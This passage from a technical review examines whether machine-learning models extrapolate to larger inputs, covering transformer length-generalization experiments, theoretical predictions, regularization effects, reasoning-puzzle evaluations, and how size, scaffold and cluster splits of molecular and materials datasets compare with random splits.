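They tried three network sizes and nine positional encodings, which are methods for giving a transformer the position of each token. Some encodings add a vector for each position, others change the attention between two tokens according to their distance, and one gives no position information. They trained each of the 27 combinations with five seeds, for a total of 135 runs per task. For a given task and seed, they trained every design on the same examples in the same order and tested it on the same examples,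 so differences in the data cannot explain why one design did better than another.

The score corrects for guessing. If *a* is the accuracy and *b* the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, the normalised accuracy is

$$\tilde a = \frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

This matters because *b* can change with size. In the majority task, the network decides whether at least half the bits are 1. Ties count as yes, so always answering yes is right 64% of the time with eight bits but only 52% with 256.

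The horizon summarises how far a network gets. It is the largest test size up to which the network keeps succeeding without a gap:

$$H = \max\{\, n : \tilde a(k) \ge 0.9 \text{ for every tested size } k \le n \,\}$$

A network that scores 95% at sizes 48 and 64, 88% at 80, and 93% at 96 has a horizon of 64. A network that fails at any of the five training sizes gets no credit. Altabaa and colleagues call a task easy if at least one of the 135 runs has a horizon of 256.

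They also kept the answers balanced as the inputs grew. In one task, the network must decide whether all bits are 1. With fair bits, a string of 32 ones would occur about once in four billion examples, so a network could almost always be right by answering no. They instead made each bit 1 with probability 2<sup>−1/*n*</sup>, which makes both answers equally likely. A string then contains about 0.7 zeros on average at every length, so the longer test is the same search for a zero over more positions. The majority task does get harder, because the network has to detect a smaller margin than in training. The share of ones typically differs from one half by 9 percentage points with 32 bits and by 3 with 256.

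A second experiment trained separate networks at each size up to 256 and tested them at that size, as a rough control for whether the task can be learned at all.

| Task | Trained and tested at the same size | Trained at 8–32, tested up to 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Are all bits 1? | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Majority | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Find the last symbol's previous occurrence and return the symbol after it (one hop) | Succeeds | Succeeds with 5 of 27 designs |
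| The same with two lookups in a row | Only at size 8 | Fails |
| Nested brackets, at most four deep | Succeeds | Fails |
| Nested brackets of one type, any depth | Only up to size 64 | Succeeds in 1 of 135 runs |
| Binary addition | Only at small sizes | Fails |
| Parity: is the number of ones odd? | Fails | Fails |

Brackets of limited depth show the clearest failure to extrapolate, since networks learned the task at every size when trained on that size. For parity, the control also failed, so the failure at 256 is not evidence of a problem specific to longer inputs. For brackets of any depth, one network trained on at most 32 pairs handled 256, while networks trained directly on 256 pairs failed. However, the directly trained networks all shared one design, and the successful network used a different one, without positional encoding. A model trained at the target size is therefore a useful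 comparison but not an upper limit on what is possible.

One success in 135 runs shows that training can find a solution that works at larger sizes, but doesn't show that it usually will. The search also selected this run using its results on the long test inputs, which someone with only short labelled inputs could not do. No positional encoding worked on every task. Relative encodings succeeded on the one-hop lookup, but only networks without any positional encoding succeeded on the brackets of unlimited depth.

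### How seven theories fared

Theorists have proposed several simplified models of what a transformer can do. Altabaa and colleagues used seven of them to label each task easy or hard, proving new results where no published result settled the question. The table shows how often each model's labels matched the results of the length experiment, which covers 16 tasks. The last model in the table applies to only six of those tasks.

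| Theory | Simplified picture of a transformer | "Hard" correct | "Easy" correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each attention step picks a single earlier position | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| AC⁰ | A shallow circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates | 4 of 6 | 4 of 10 |
| TC⁰ | The same, with gates that can also count | 2 of 2 | 6 of 14 |
| C-RASP | A program that counts earlier positions | 8 of 9 | 5 of 7 |
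| MPC | Many machines that exchange messages in rounds | 2 of 2 | 6 of 14 |
| BAPO | A narrow channel from earlier to later text | 4 of 6 | 4 of 10 |
| Sensitivity | Tasks are hard if many single bits can change the answer | 1 of 1 | 4 of 5 |
| All | | 27 of 34 | 33 of 68 |

Predictions that a task would be hard were right 79% of the time, while predictions that a task would be easy were right only 49% of the time. A difference is to be expected, because if no network of a given type can solve a task at every size, training cannot find one that does. To show that a task is easy, however, a theorist typically designs a network by hand that solves it, or shows only that no known limit rules it out, and neither guarantees that training will find such a network.

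Part of the difference arises because most tasks turned out to be hard. If labels had been assigned at random, about 61% of the "hard" labels and 39% of the "easy" labels would have been right. Labelling all 16 tasks hard would have given 10 correct answers, as many as Star-free and more than AC⁰, TC⁰, MPC or BAPO, which each had 8. Only C-RASP did better, with 13. One of its three errors was labelling the one-hop lookup hard, because C-RASP programs, unlike real attention, cannot select which positions to read based on the content of the text.

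A theory can also make a correct prediction but give the wrong explanation for it. Several theories label parity hard because the networks they describe cannot express it at every length. But here the obstacle was the training process. There are only 256 different strings of eight bits, so a network could have memorised the answer for each, yet even with 65,536 training examples, the networks' accuracy on their own training examples was between 50% and 59%.

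### Modular addition at twice the training length

Transformers have done better on parity with other training settings. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, studied modular addition, in which the network adds a list of numbers and gives the remainder after division by *m*. Parity is the case *m* = 2. Their transformer learned parity for ten-bit strings from 364 examples, while the transformers of Altabaa and colleagues failed with eight bits. Altabaa and colleagues used one learning rate and 2,048 steps, whereas Ebrahimi and colleagues tried three learning rates and trained for up to 250,000 steps. Even so, their transformer did not learn parity for 20-bit strings when trained on the final answer alone.

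They then tested every network at twice its longest training length. The table gives the normalised accuracy for *m* = 3, where the networks trained on sequences of up to 20 numbers and were tested on sequences of 40. The LSTM is a standard recurrent network, and the Dense-SSM is a recurrent network that updates its state by multiplying it by a matrix computed from the current input.

| Network | Labels in training | Only length 20 in training | Lengths 2 to 20 in training |
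|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Running totals, written after the input | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| LSTM | Final answer only | 0.12 | 0.96 |
| Dense-SSM | Final answer only | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| LSTM | Running total at every number | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dense-SSM | Running total at every number | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All these networks could learn the task at the training lengths. When only the final answer has a label, the recurrent networks need a mix of training lengths to work on longer sequences. If every training sequence has 20 numbers, training checks the state only after 20 steps, and the network may store the total differently after 40. With a mix of lengths, the network has to store the total in the same way after any number of steps. Labelling every step has the same effect, even if all the sequences have the same length. For the same reason, the opening example on molecules needed a second training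 size to choose between the sum and mean readouts.

No transformer in the study scored above 0.04 at twice the training length. Many of these low scores reveal little about the effect of length, because transformers that saw only the final answer rarely learned the task even at the training lengths. The transformers that wrote out running totals are a fairer test, since they learned the task easily and still failed on longer sequences. Their design follows GPT-2, which learns a separate vector for each position. The vectors for positions beyond the longest training sequence are never trained, which makes failure there almost certain, so the result may not hold for other positional encodings.

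Ebrahimi and colleagues also measured whether learning one length helps with another. They found the smallest number of examples *N*ₙ that suffices to learn length *n* alone, and the number *N*<sub>joint</sub> that suffices to learn all lengths up to *L* together. The sharing factor is

$$\frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L} N_n}{N_{\text{joint}}}$$

The number of training examples that separate networks for each length need in total can be divided by the number that one network for all lengths needs. This ratio is above 1 if training on some lengths helps with others. For transformers that write out running totals, it was as low as 0.28, so the single network needed more than three times as many examples as the separate networks combined. Recurrent networks had ratios well above 1 in the settings where they also succeeded at twice the training length. Measuring the ratio requires no test input longer than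 the training inputs, so it could give an early warning of failure on longer inputs when long labelled examples are unavailable. The evidence is a correlation between the ratio and success on longer inputs, across a few types of network on two artificial tasks.

### How long the training sequences need to be

A few longer training sequences may be worth more than many additional short ones. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, prove this for an idealised case. Their transformers have no positional encoding and round every number to a fixed precision, so their behaviour can change only a limited number of times as they read a sequence. Let *C* be an upper limit on that number of changes, *s* the number of different symbols, and *N* the number of random training sequences of length up to *K*. The error at any greater length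 is then, with high probability, at most

$$\frac{B}{N\,a(K)}, \qquad a(K) = \Pr\left[\text{Binomial}(K, 1/s) \ge C\right]$$

where *B* depends mainly on the sizes of the networks. The factor *a(K)* is a lower bound on the chance that a training sequence is long enough to pass through all the changes.

With two symbols and *C* = 10, *a(K)* is zero for *K* below 10, about 0.001 at *K* = 10, and 0.59 at *K* = 20. Doubling the length from 10 to 20 reduces the number of sequences the bound requires by a factor of about 600. Doubling it again to 40 reduces that number by less than another factor of two, and from there adding sequences helps more than lengthening them. The result explains why a threshold exists, but it cannot predict where the threshold lies for realistic networks, because the formula for *C* gives enormous values for them. It also assumes that training finds a network that fits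 every training sequence exactly.

### Training time, weight decay and dropout

The same architecture and data can give very different results on long sequences if the training procedure changes. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 400 million parameters on texts of about 2,000 tokens and tested them at many points during training on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. The tests came from RULER, a collection of artificial tasks that mostly involve finding information in a long text.

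With weight decay, a standard technique that keeps pulling the weights towards zero, results on the longer texts peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 training steps and then got worse. Without weight decay, they peaked at 44,000 steps, with a RULER score 55% higher, and had fallen to almost half that peak by the end of training. Validation on texts of the training length would not reveal this decline.

Dropout, another standard technique, helped, but its position in the network mattered. During training, dropout sets a random share *p* of the numbers in a vector to zero and divides the rest by 1 − *p*, which keeps the average unchanged. Transformers usually apply it before a normalisation step that divides the vector by its typical size. Suppose all entries equal 1 and *p* = 0.3. Dropout changes each entry to either 0 or 1.43, and the average stays at 1. But the mean of the squares rises from 1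 to 1.43, so normalisation divides by its square root, 1.20, and the average drops to 0.84. The finished model runs without dropout, so the next layer receives an average of 1 instead of the 0.84 it was trained on. In a real network the shift is smaller, because dropout affects only part of the vector.

Applying dropout after normalisation avoids this shift. Vasylenko and colleagues also developed a version, VPAD, that keeps the spread of the values nearly unchanged. They tested these options on SmolLM3, a language model with three billion parameters. They trained it further on texts of 4,000 tokens. The table shows RULER scores at increasing lengths and the score on a needle test, in which the model must find one fact in a long irrelevant text.

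| Further training | RULER, 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K | Needle test, 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, no dropout | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Dropout before normalisation | 76.1 | 22.5 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Dropout after normalisation | 74.1 | 50.6 | 40.2 | 25.5 | 100.0 |
| VPAD | 77.8 | 54.3 | 44.1 | 27.4 | 99.2 |

The model with the best score at the training length fails at twice that length. Someone who chose the training procedure by the 4K score would therefore pick the worst one for longer texts, much as someone who chose by QM9 scores would pick the wrong networks for some properties of larger molecules. All four models had some attention layers limited to the previous 4,000 tokens, so this limit cannot explain the differences between them. Well-placed dropout also helped models trained from scratch and Mamba2, a recurrent architecture.

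### Learning rates in a network that fits perfectly

In a very simple recurrent network, one can see exactly how two equally good solutions come apart beyond the training length. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, trained a linear network to predict the next value *y* of a noisy signal. Its prediction is a weighted sum of all earlier values:

$$\hat y_{k+1} = \sum_{i=0}^{k} M_i\, y_{k-i}, \qquad M_i = W_3 W_1^{\,i} W_2$$

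The matrices *W* are the network's parameters. Training on sequences of *T* steps determines only the first *T* weights *M*ᵢ. Kamber and Parhi prove that if the network's state is large enough, it can achieve the lowest possible training error with any possible set of eigenvalues for *W*₁. These eigenvalues control how the later weights behave. If the largest relevant eigenvalue is 1.01, its contribution grows by 17% over 16 steps, but by a factor of about 10⁴³ over 10,000 steps.

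The networks were trained on sequences of 4, 8 or 16 steps and tested on 10,000. The best possible prediction error is known at every length, so the measured error cannot be mistaken for noise in the signal. Networks trained with a small learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the weights, stayed close to the best possible error. Above a certain learning rate, training produced networks that fitted the short sequences just as well but failed on longer ones. Still higher rates led to larger eigenvalues and worse failures.

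This does not mean small learning rates are generally better. Kamber and Parhi point out that Anil and colleagues found the opposite for transformers in 2022. The experiment covers only a one-layer linear network, and every learning rate started from the same initial weights. But it does show that the training data and training error together can leave a model's behaviour at longer lengths completely undetermined, so that it depends on an optimiser setting.

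### Whether longer texts test more than length

A long test text can be long in ways that make very different demands on a model. One cheap way to make one is to join unrelated documents. If document B follows an unrelated document A, then the best prediction for the next word of B does not depend on A:

$$p(\text{next word} \mid A, \text{ start of } B) = p(\text{next word} \mid \text{start of } B)$$

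This is the text equivalent of placing two molecules far apart. A model that uses only the text from the start of B onward can be as accurate as one that uses the whole text. A good score therefore shows that length alone doesn't reduce accuracy, which is useful to know because many models fail just beyond their training length, but it doesn't show that the model uses distant information. Comparing the model's error when given the full text with its error when given only the last few thousand tokens would show whether the distant part matters.

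The needle test requires slightly more, because the model has to find one distant fact, but the rest of the text is still padding. This matters a lot in the SmolLM3 results, where dropout after normalisation gives a perfect needle score at 64 times the training length, but the RULER score drops from 74 to 26 at only eight times that length. In some of the tasks of Altabaa and colleagues, longer inputs also add only padding. The model has to give the symbol at a given position, but the length experiment uses only the first 20 positions, so no question refers to the extra symbols. Altabaa and colleagues therefore left these tasks out of the comparison with the theories. In the majority task, by contrast, every additional bit can affect the answer.

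If the additional text is useful, even a constant score can be a sign of failure. In some tasks in HELMET, another collection of long-text tests, longer texts contain more solved examples to learn from. Vasylenko and colleagues trained SmolLM3 on 8,000 tokens with dropout after normalisation, and it scored between 60 and 64 at every length from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens, so it learned little from the additional examples. The released SmolLM3 base model, which had trained on much longer texts, improved from 54.5 at 8,000 tokens to 78.2 at 64,000. This comparison does not isolate the effect of training length, because the base model was also trained on about 100 billion additional tokens, compared with 1.5 billion for the first model. The best variant from Vasylenko and colleagues, which combined VPAD with an adjustment to attention for long inputs, did benefit from the additional examples, improving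 from 62.5 at 8,000 tokens to 76.6 at 256,000.

### Pretrained models and larger puzzles

Testing a language model on larger and larger puzzles shows how its accuracy changes with size, but it doesn't cleanly separate training sizes from test sizes, because outsiders rarely know which problem sizes the model's pretraining covered. The same is true of foundation models for molecules.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, on four kinds of puzzle at increasing sizes. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Accuracy was high for small puzzles and fell to zero for large ones, and the models eventually wrote less reasoning as the puzzles grew. Shojaee and colleagues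 interpreted this as a limit on the models' ability to reason, and the paper started a dispute about the test.

In a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Lawsen objected that some failures were caused by the test itself. The models had to list every move of the shortest solution, which has 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* discs. At roughly ten tokens per move, 12 discs need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, so 13 discs exceed the models' output limit of 64,000 tokens. In another puzzle, the models had to ferry pairs of people across a river in a boat that holds three, under rules about who may be together. This is impossible with six or more pairs, so every answer in those cases counted as a failure. Lawsen also reported that models could write a correct program to generate the moves for 15 discs.

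The objection about impossible puzzles is decisive for those puzzles, but the output limit explains less. Listing the moves for ten discs takes only about 10,000 tokens, so a failure there needs another explanation, possibly a small, constant error rate. If a model gets each move right with probability 0.999, it completes all 127 moves for seven discs 88% of the time, all 1,023 moves for ten discs 36% of the time, and all 4,095 moves for 12 discs less than 2% of the time. Accuracy on whole puzzles then falls to almost zero even though the model handles each move equally well at every size. Asking for a program instead of a list of moves avoids this problem but tests something else, because a model could recall the standard program for the Tower of Hanoi, which appears in many textbooks.

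Altabaa and colleagues checked whether output limits affected their own tests of pretrained models. They gave five models inputs of 8 to 128 bits, symbols or nodes. Without written reasoning, the models succeeded up to size 128 only on the simplest tasks, such as checking whether all bits are 1. They failed at the majority task, which tiny transformers had learned from a few thousand examples. The number of tokens is unlikely to explain this failure, since a string of 128 bits is far shorter than the texts such models train on.

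With reasoning switched on, GPT-5, a model from August 2025, solved most of the tasks up to size 128. Binary addition was one of the exceptions, and the output limit distorted its results. Depending on the format, between 3% and 25% of the answers ran out of tokens and were counted as wrong. This happened most often at intermediate sizes, so accuracy sometimes rose again for larger numbers. Excluding the unfinished answers would have raised accuracy by up to 58 percentage points at some sizes. It would not have changed which tasks counted as solved, because GPT-5 would still have fallen short of 90% on the largest additions.

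The models in the original puzzle dispute date from early 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. The older models' scores don't indicate how large a puzzle current models can solve.

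## Whether size splits really test extrapolation

Researchers usually describe a size split as a test of extrapolation. One objection is that, by a common geometric definition, a random split requires extrapolation too. Another is that many groups held out as unfamiliar closely resemble the training data, according to studies that measured the similarity between training and test sets in existing splits.

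### Extrapolation as leaving the convex hull

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, treat each input as a point with one coordinate per feature. The convex hull of the training set is the smallest convex region that contains all the training points. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. It consists of all weighted averages of the training points *x*ᵢ:

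$$\mathrm{Hull} = \Big\{ \sum_i w_i x_i \;:\; w_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i w_i = 1 \Big\}$$

By this definition, prediction inside the hull is interpolation and prediction outside it is extrapolation. Balestriero and colleagues argue that in more than about 100 dimensions, almost every new point lies outside the hull, even if it comes from the same source as the training data.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose there are 1,000 training points and the features are independent of each other. For any one feature, a new point has a value above or below all 1,000 training values with probability 2/1,001, or about 0.2%. With 1,000 features, the chance that every value stays within its training range is only 14%. The chance of landing in the hull is lower still, because the hull leaves out the corners of the box that these ranges form. For points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions, a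 theorem from 1988 says that the chance goes to zero as *d* grows, if the number of training points stays below

$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

With 100 dimensions, this is about 11 trillion points.

Even when images are represented by a trained network's features, most test images fall outside the convex hull of the training images unless only a few features are used. Balestriero and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and randomly selected some of its 512 internal features. With ten features, 90% of the ImageNet test images were inside the hull of the training images. With 20 features, 26% were inside, and with 30, only 1% were.

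*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already used the same definition and noted that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even when training and test examples share one distribution. *Over-parameterization* (2022) agrees that test images lie outside the hull but adds that they lie only a limited distance outside. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) notes that the hull may therefore be too strict a limit on where to use a model, and describes another work's proposal to enlarge the hull.

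Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the hull is a poor guide to how well a model generalises. That is a good reason to avoid the hull definition, but size splits still differ from random ones. Both count as extrapolation under the hull definition, so it cannot explain why the same network may be accurate on one and useless on the other. Extrapolation in size concerns a single variable, whose range in the training set is easy to check. If the training molecules have up to nine heavy atoms, a molecule with 12 is outside that range whatever its other features are. In a random split, a test molecule is almost never outside the range. With 110,000 training molecules, the chance that a random test molecule is larger than all of them is less than one in 110,000.

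The objection does expose a limit of the term "extrapolation". A chain of 30 nodes is far longer than any in a training set that stops at ten, but all its local patterns already occur in the shorter chains. An input can therefore be larger than any in training without being unfamiliar in the ways that affect the model's predictions.

### Held-out materials that resemble the training data

Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) examined this problem for crystals in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*. They held out one group of materials at a time, such as all those containing magnesium or all those with a particular symmetry, and trained on the rest. They built more than 700 such tests, each with at least 200 test materials, from three databases of 76,000 to about a million entries. The models included ensembles of decision trees, a graph network called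 ALIGNN, and a language model that reads descriptions of crystals. The main task was to predict formation energy per atom, the energy change when a material forms from its elements.

They scored the models by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

where *ȳ* is the average of the test values. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts *ȳ* scores 0. When Li and colleagues left out one element at a time from the Materials Project database, ALIGNN scored above 0.95 in 85% of the tests, and a much simpler tree ensemble did so in 68%. With one symmetry group (space group) left out at a time, ALIGNN scored above 0.95 every time. The models did badly on only a few elements, mainly hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

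To find out why, Li and colleagues represented each material by a vector and reduced the vectors to two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. For the tests in the table below, the vectors came from the trained ALIGNN network, except in the fifth-period test, where they were the chemical and structural features given to the tree ensemble. Li and colleagues then estimated the density of training materials at each test material's position, and counted the test material as covered by the training data if that density was above a threshold.

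| Left out of training | Database | Test materials covered by training data |
|---|---|---|
| Elements of the fifth period | Materials Project | 93% |
| Materials with five or more elements | Materials Project | 92% |
| Magnesium | JARVIS | 76% |
| Oxygen | JARVIS | 13% |
| Hydrogen | OQMD | 13% |

For oxygen, *R*² was above 0.9 on the covered materials and close to 0 on the others. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish test sets that merely have a different distribution from those outside the region the training data cover.

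The test on materials with five or more elements is the closest to a size split, since these materials have more elements than any in training. ALIGNN's error on them was lower than on new materials with fewer elements, and it fell steadily as the training set grew, although earlier work had presented success on this test as an ability that emerges in large networks. For hydrogen, by contrast, increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million materials raised the error fivefold. More data of the same kind can't be relied on to help when the test data differ from the training data, which fits Yehudai and colleagues' theorem that adding more small graphs doesn't help if a local pattern is still missing.

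The two-dimensional map is a weak point of this analysis. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight similar methods to the corners of high-dimensional cubes. Every corner is outside the hull of the others, but many appear surrounded in the flattened pictures. They didn't test UMAP, but it also discards most of the dimensions. Except in the fifth-period test, the vectors also come from the network being tested, and that network may wrongly place an unfamiliar material among familiar ones. Still, the large difference in *R*² suggests that the map captures something real. The results apply only partly to size, because none of the held-out groups consists of larger structures and an energy per atom doesn't grow with size.

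### How different scaffold and cluster splits are from random ones

For molecules, the usual harder alternatives to a random split are scaffold splits and cluster splits. A cluster split groups similar molecules and keeps each group on one side. Reimer, Do and Green (2026), in *Chemical space separation*, measured whether these splits really separate training from test molecules. They described each molecule by a fingerprint, a list of the small arrangements of atoms that it contains. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules *A* and *B* is the number of arrangements they share divided by the number found in either. The cross-split overlap averages this similarity over all pairs of a training molecule and a test molecule:

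$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{|N|\,|M|} \sum_{A \in N} \sum_{B \in M} \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Reimer and colleagues split each of eight datasets into training and test sets five times at random, five times by scaffold and five times by clusters based on UMAP. In three datasets, neither the scaffold nor the cluster splits differed significantly from the random splits in how much the training and test sets overlapped. In two others, only the scaffold splits had less overlap than the random splits.

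Scaffold splits resemble random ones when few molecules share a scaffold. If every molecule had its own scaffold, the two methods would be identical. Across the eight datasets, the overlap was lower when there were more molecules per scaffold, with a rank correlation of −0.88. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction* (Fooladi, Vu and colleagues, 2025) found an average of only 1.93 molecules per scaffold in eight other datasets.

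The evidence that UMAP splits are also close to random is weaker, because near-copies barely change an average over all pairs. Suppose a test molecule has a similarity of 0.1 to each of 1,000 training molecules. Replacing one of those with a near-copy at 0.9 raises the average only from 0.1 to 0.1008, although a model could now get the answer almost directly from the near-copy. In one of the three datasets, BBBP, the overlap did not change significantly, but all five models had a ROC-AUC 0.09 to 0.15 lower on the UMAP splits. ROC-AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.

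Reimer and colleagues also report that only five of 34 combinations of model and dataset performed significantly differently on UMAP splits than on random ones. But with five splits of each kind, the smallest possible *p*-value in their test is 2/252, or 0.008, and correcting for 34 comparisons raises it to 0.27. The simpler models, which apparently had one score per split, therefore could not have reached significance however badly they did.

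A clearer measure is each test molecule's similarity to its nearest training molecule. In *Do Larger Models Really Win in Drug Discovery?*, Guo and Ding (2026) calculated this for 11,301 compounds tested against a cancer-related protein. The average similarity was 0.80 with random splits, 0.70 with scaffold splits and 0.46 with splits between clusters.

### What similarity measures miss about size

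Fooladi and colleagues compared ten ways to split a dataset, including by size. They held out the heaviest fifth of the molecules in each dataset and, in a separate test, the lightest fifth. They trained 14 kinds of model and compared the ROC-AUC on the held-out molecules with that on a random sample of the remaining ones. Averaged over the eight datasets, the ROC-AUC was lower on the held-out molecules by 0.02 for scaffold splits, 0.05 for the heaviest molecules, 0.07 for the lightest and 0.11 for UMAP clusters. Heavier molecules were thus moderately harder for the models on these tasks, such as predicting whether a compound blocks a liver enzyme.

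Fooladi and colleagues conclude that models generalise better to larger molecules than to smaller ones. Nearly all of the difference comes from a single dataset, on HIV, where the drop is 0.15 for the lightest molecules and 0.05 for the heaviest. Without it, the average drops are 0.057 and 0.054.

They also measured the distance from each test molecule to its five nearest training molecules in two ways, which gave different results for size splits. Measured by fingerprints, the most distant test sets came from UMAP clusters and from Lo-Hi, a method that removes molecules until no test molecule has a similarity above 0.4 to any training molecule. The other measure matches the atoms of two molecules, together with their surroundings, and adds up the differences. By that measure, the heaviest molecules were farthest away, with a median distance of 237, compared with 185 for Lo-Hi and 120 for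 random splits. Unmatched atoms add to this distance, so a difference in size alone tends to increase it.

Fingerprints have the opposite bias. The usual kind records which arrangements occur within two bonds of an atom, but not how often. All straight-chain alkanes with seven or more carbons therefore have the same fingerprint, so heptane and a 100-carbon chain have a similarity of 1. An audit based on these fingerprints would detect no extrapolation, although several interatomic potentials fail on alkanes longer than those in training. Across the ten splits, fingerprint distance still predicted the drop in accuracy better than the atom-matching measure did, with rank correlations of about 0.9 and about 0.7. But all the tasks were yes-or-no questions about biological effects, and a property that grows with every added atom could give a different result.

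Other measures also have problems. *Benchmarking machine learning and molecular dynamics methods* points out that fingerprint similarity is close to zero for any truly new compound, and that a distance based on general molecular properties can depend mostly on a few properties that vary widely.

### Varying the similarity by degrees

A single split tests a model at only one level of similarity. Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating generalizability of artificial intelligence models for molecular datasets*, developed SPECTRA, which produces a series of splits from very similar to very different. For small molecules, it works as follows:

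1. Link every pair of molecules whose similarity exceeds a threshold.
2. Put the molecules in random order.
3. Keep the first molecule and delete each of its linked neighbours with probability *p*. Continue with the next remaining molecule until the end of the list.
4. Divide the molecules that are left into a training set (80%) and a test set (20%).
5. Train and test the model, then repeat for values of *p* from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, with three splits at each step.

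When *p* = 0, nothing is deleted and the split is random, and when *p* = 1, no linked pairs remain. The area under the curve of accuracy against *p* summarises how well the model performs across the whole range.

Ektefaie and colleagues developed SPECTRA for DNA and protein sequences. They tested models that predict whether tuberculosis bacteria resist the antibiotic rifampicin. Logistic regression, a simple linear method, had a ROC-AUC above 0.9 at *p* = 0 but only about 0.5 at *p* = 1, while three neural networks stayed above 0.7. Reimer and colleagues applied SPECTRA to their eight molecular datasets. The ordinary random, scaffold and UMAP splits all had overlaps corresponding to *p* between 0 and 0.2, and accuracy generally fell as the overlap decreased further.

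SPECTRA deletes data to separate the two sets, which causes part of that fall. If a dataset consists of 100 families of ten linked molecules, setting *p* = 1 leaves one molecule per family, and the training set shrinks from 800 to 80. Reimer and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. Also training a model on a random 80 of the original molecules would show how much of the fall comes from having less data.

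### Whether in-distribution accuracy predicts out-of-distribution accuracy

The best model on a random split is not always the best on unfamiliar inputs, so developers cannot choose models by random splits alone. The ranking of networks barely changed on Alchemy's size split, but it reversed for some properties in QMALL. Fooladi and colleagues studied whether rankings carry over, using more than 11,000 trained models. The table gives the correlation between the models' ROC-AUC on familiar molecules and on held-out ones.

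| Split | Classical models | Graph networks | Pretrained graph networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Scaffold | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| K-means clusters | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Lo-Hi | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

Fooladi and colleagues infer that choosing a model by its in-distribution accuracy works when the new molecules are similar to the training molecules and becomes unreliable as they grow more different.

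However, these correlations pool all eight datasets, and some datasets are easier than others. If every model scores about 0.88 on one dataset and 0.67 on another, both in and out of distribution, the pooled correlation is high even if the scores don't help in choosing between models on either dataset. The low correlations can also reflect differences between datasets rather than between models. For Lo-Hi, the eight datasets' average scores in and out of distribution have a correlation of about 0.22, close to the values in the table. For the split that holds out the heaviest molecules, the averages have a correlation of about 0.91, but this doesn't show that the best model at familiar weights is also the best at higher ones.

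Anyone choosing a model needs to know the correlation within a dataset. With one of the cluster methods, it was positive for one dataset, near zero for another and negative for a third. The models' scores were also so close together that much of their ranking may be due to chance. The choice of score matters too, because on the heaviest molecules ROC-AUC had a correlation of only 0.36 with the share of active compounds among a model's top 100 candidates, the lowest for any split.

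Guo and Ding compared families of models on 26 prediction tasks. With random splits, classical models such as decision-tree ensembles won 73% of the comparisons. With splits between clusters, they won 21%, while graph networks won 37% and pretrained models that read molecules as text won 40%. Part of this reversal arose because Guo and Ding reported each network at the training stage where it did best on the test data. When they averaged the last three stages instead, the networks won less often and classical models led most consistently. The margins were also small. On toxicity tasks, the lead of classical models over the text-based ones shrank from 0.032 with random splits to 0.005 with cluster splits, on a scale from 0 to 1.

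In *BOOM*, Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025) split molecules by property value, regardless of size. They used eight properties from QM9 and two from a collection of about 10,000 crystal-forming molecules. For each property, they held out the molecules with the rarest values, mostly the highest and lowest, which made up about a tenth of the dataset. They tested 12 models, and even the best one had an average error three times as high on these molecules as on ordinary ones.

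A factor of three is hard to interpret without a baseline. If a property follows a bell curve, a model that always predicts the average has a root-mean-square error 2.7 times as high on the outer tenth as on the rest. An accurate model whose error triples may still be far better than this baseline. The more useful result is that in about half of the ten tasks, the model with the lowest error on ordinary molecules did not have the lowest error on extreme ones. For heat capacity, MolFormer's error was 28% lower than MACE's on ordinary molecules but almost 15 times as high as MACE's on extreme ones.

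*Assessing the Generalizability of Machine Learning and Physics-Based Methods with DNA-Encoded Libraries* describes a similar pattern in a public competition to predict which molecules bind to three proteins. Accuracy fell as the test molecules became less like the training molecules, and doing better on familiar molecules did not always mean doing better on unfamiliar ones.

### The case for random splits

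A random split is the right test when a model will be used on the same mix of inputs it was trained on. Suppose a company has measured a random tenth of a fixed library of compounds and wants predictions for the rest. A random split of the measured tenth estimates the error to expect on the rest, while a test on only the largest compounds would exaggerate that error and might favour the wrong model. Guo and Ding likewise match random splits to work within a well-sampled library, and splits between clusters to the search for new kinds of molecule. Valence Labs' *Better benchmarks for ML drug discovery* reports that the best models for finding new kinds of active molecule differ from the best models for refining known molecules.

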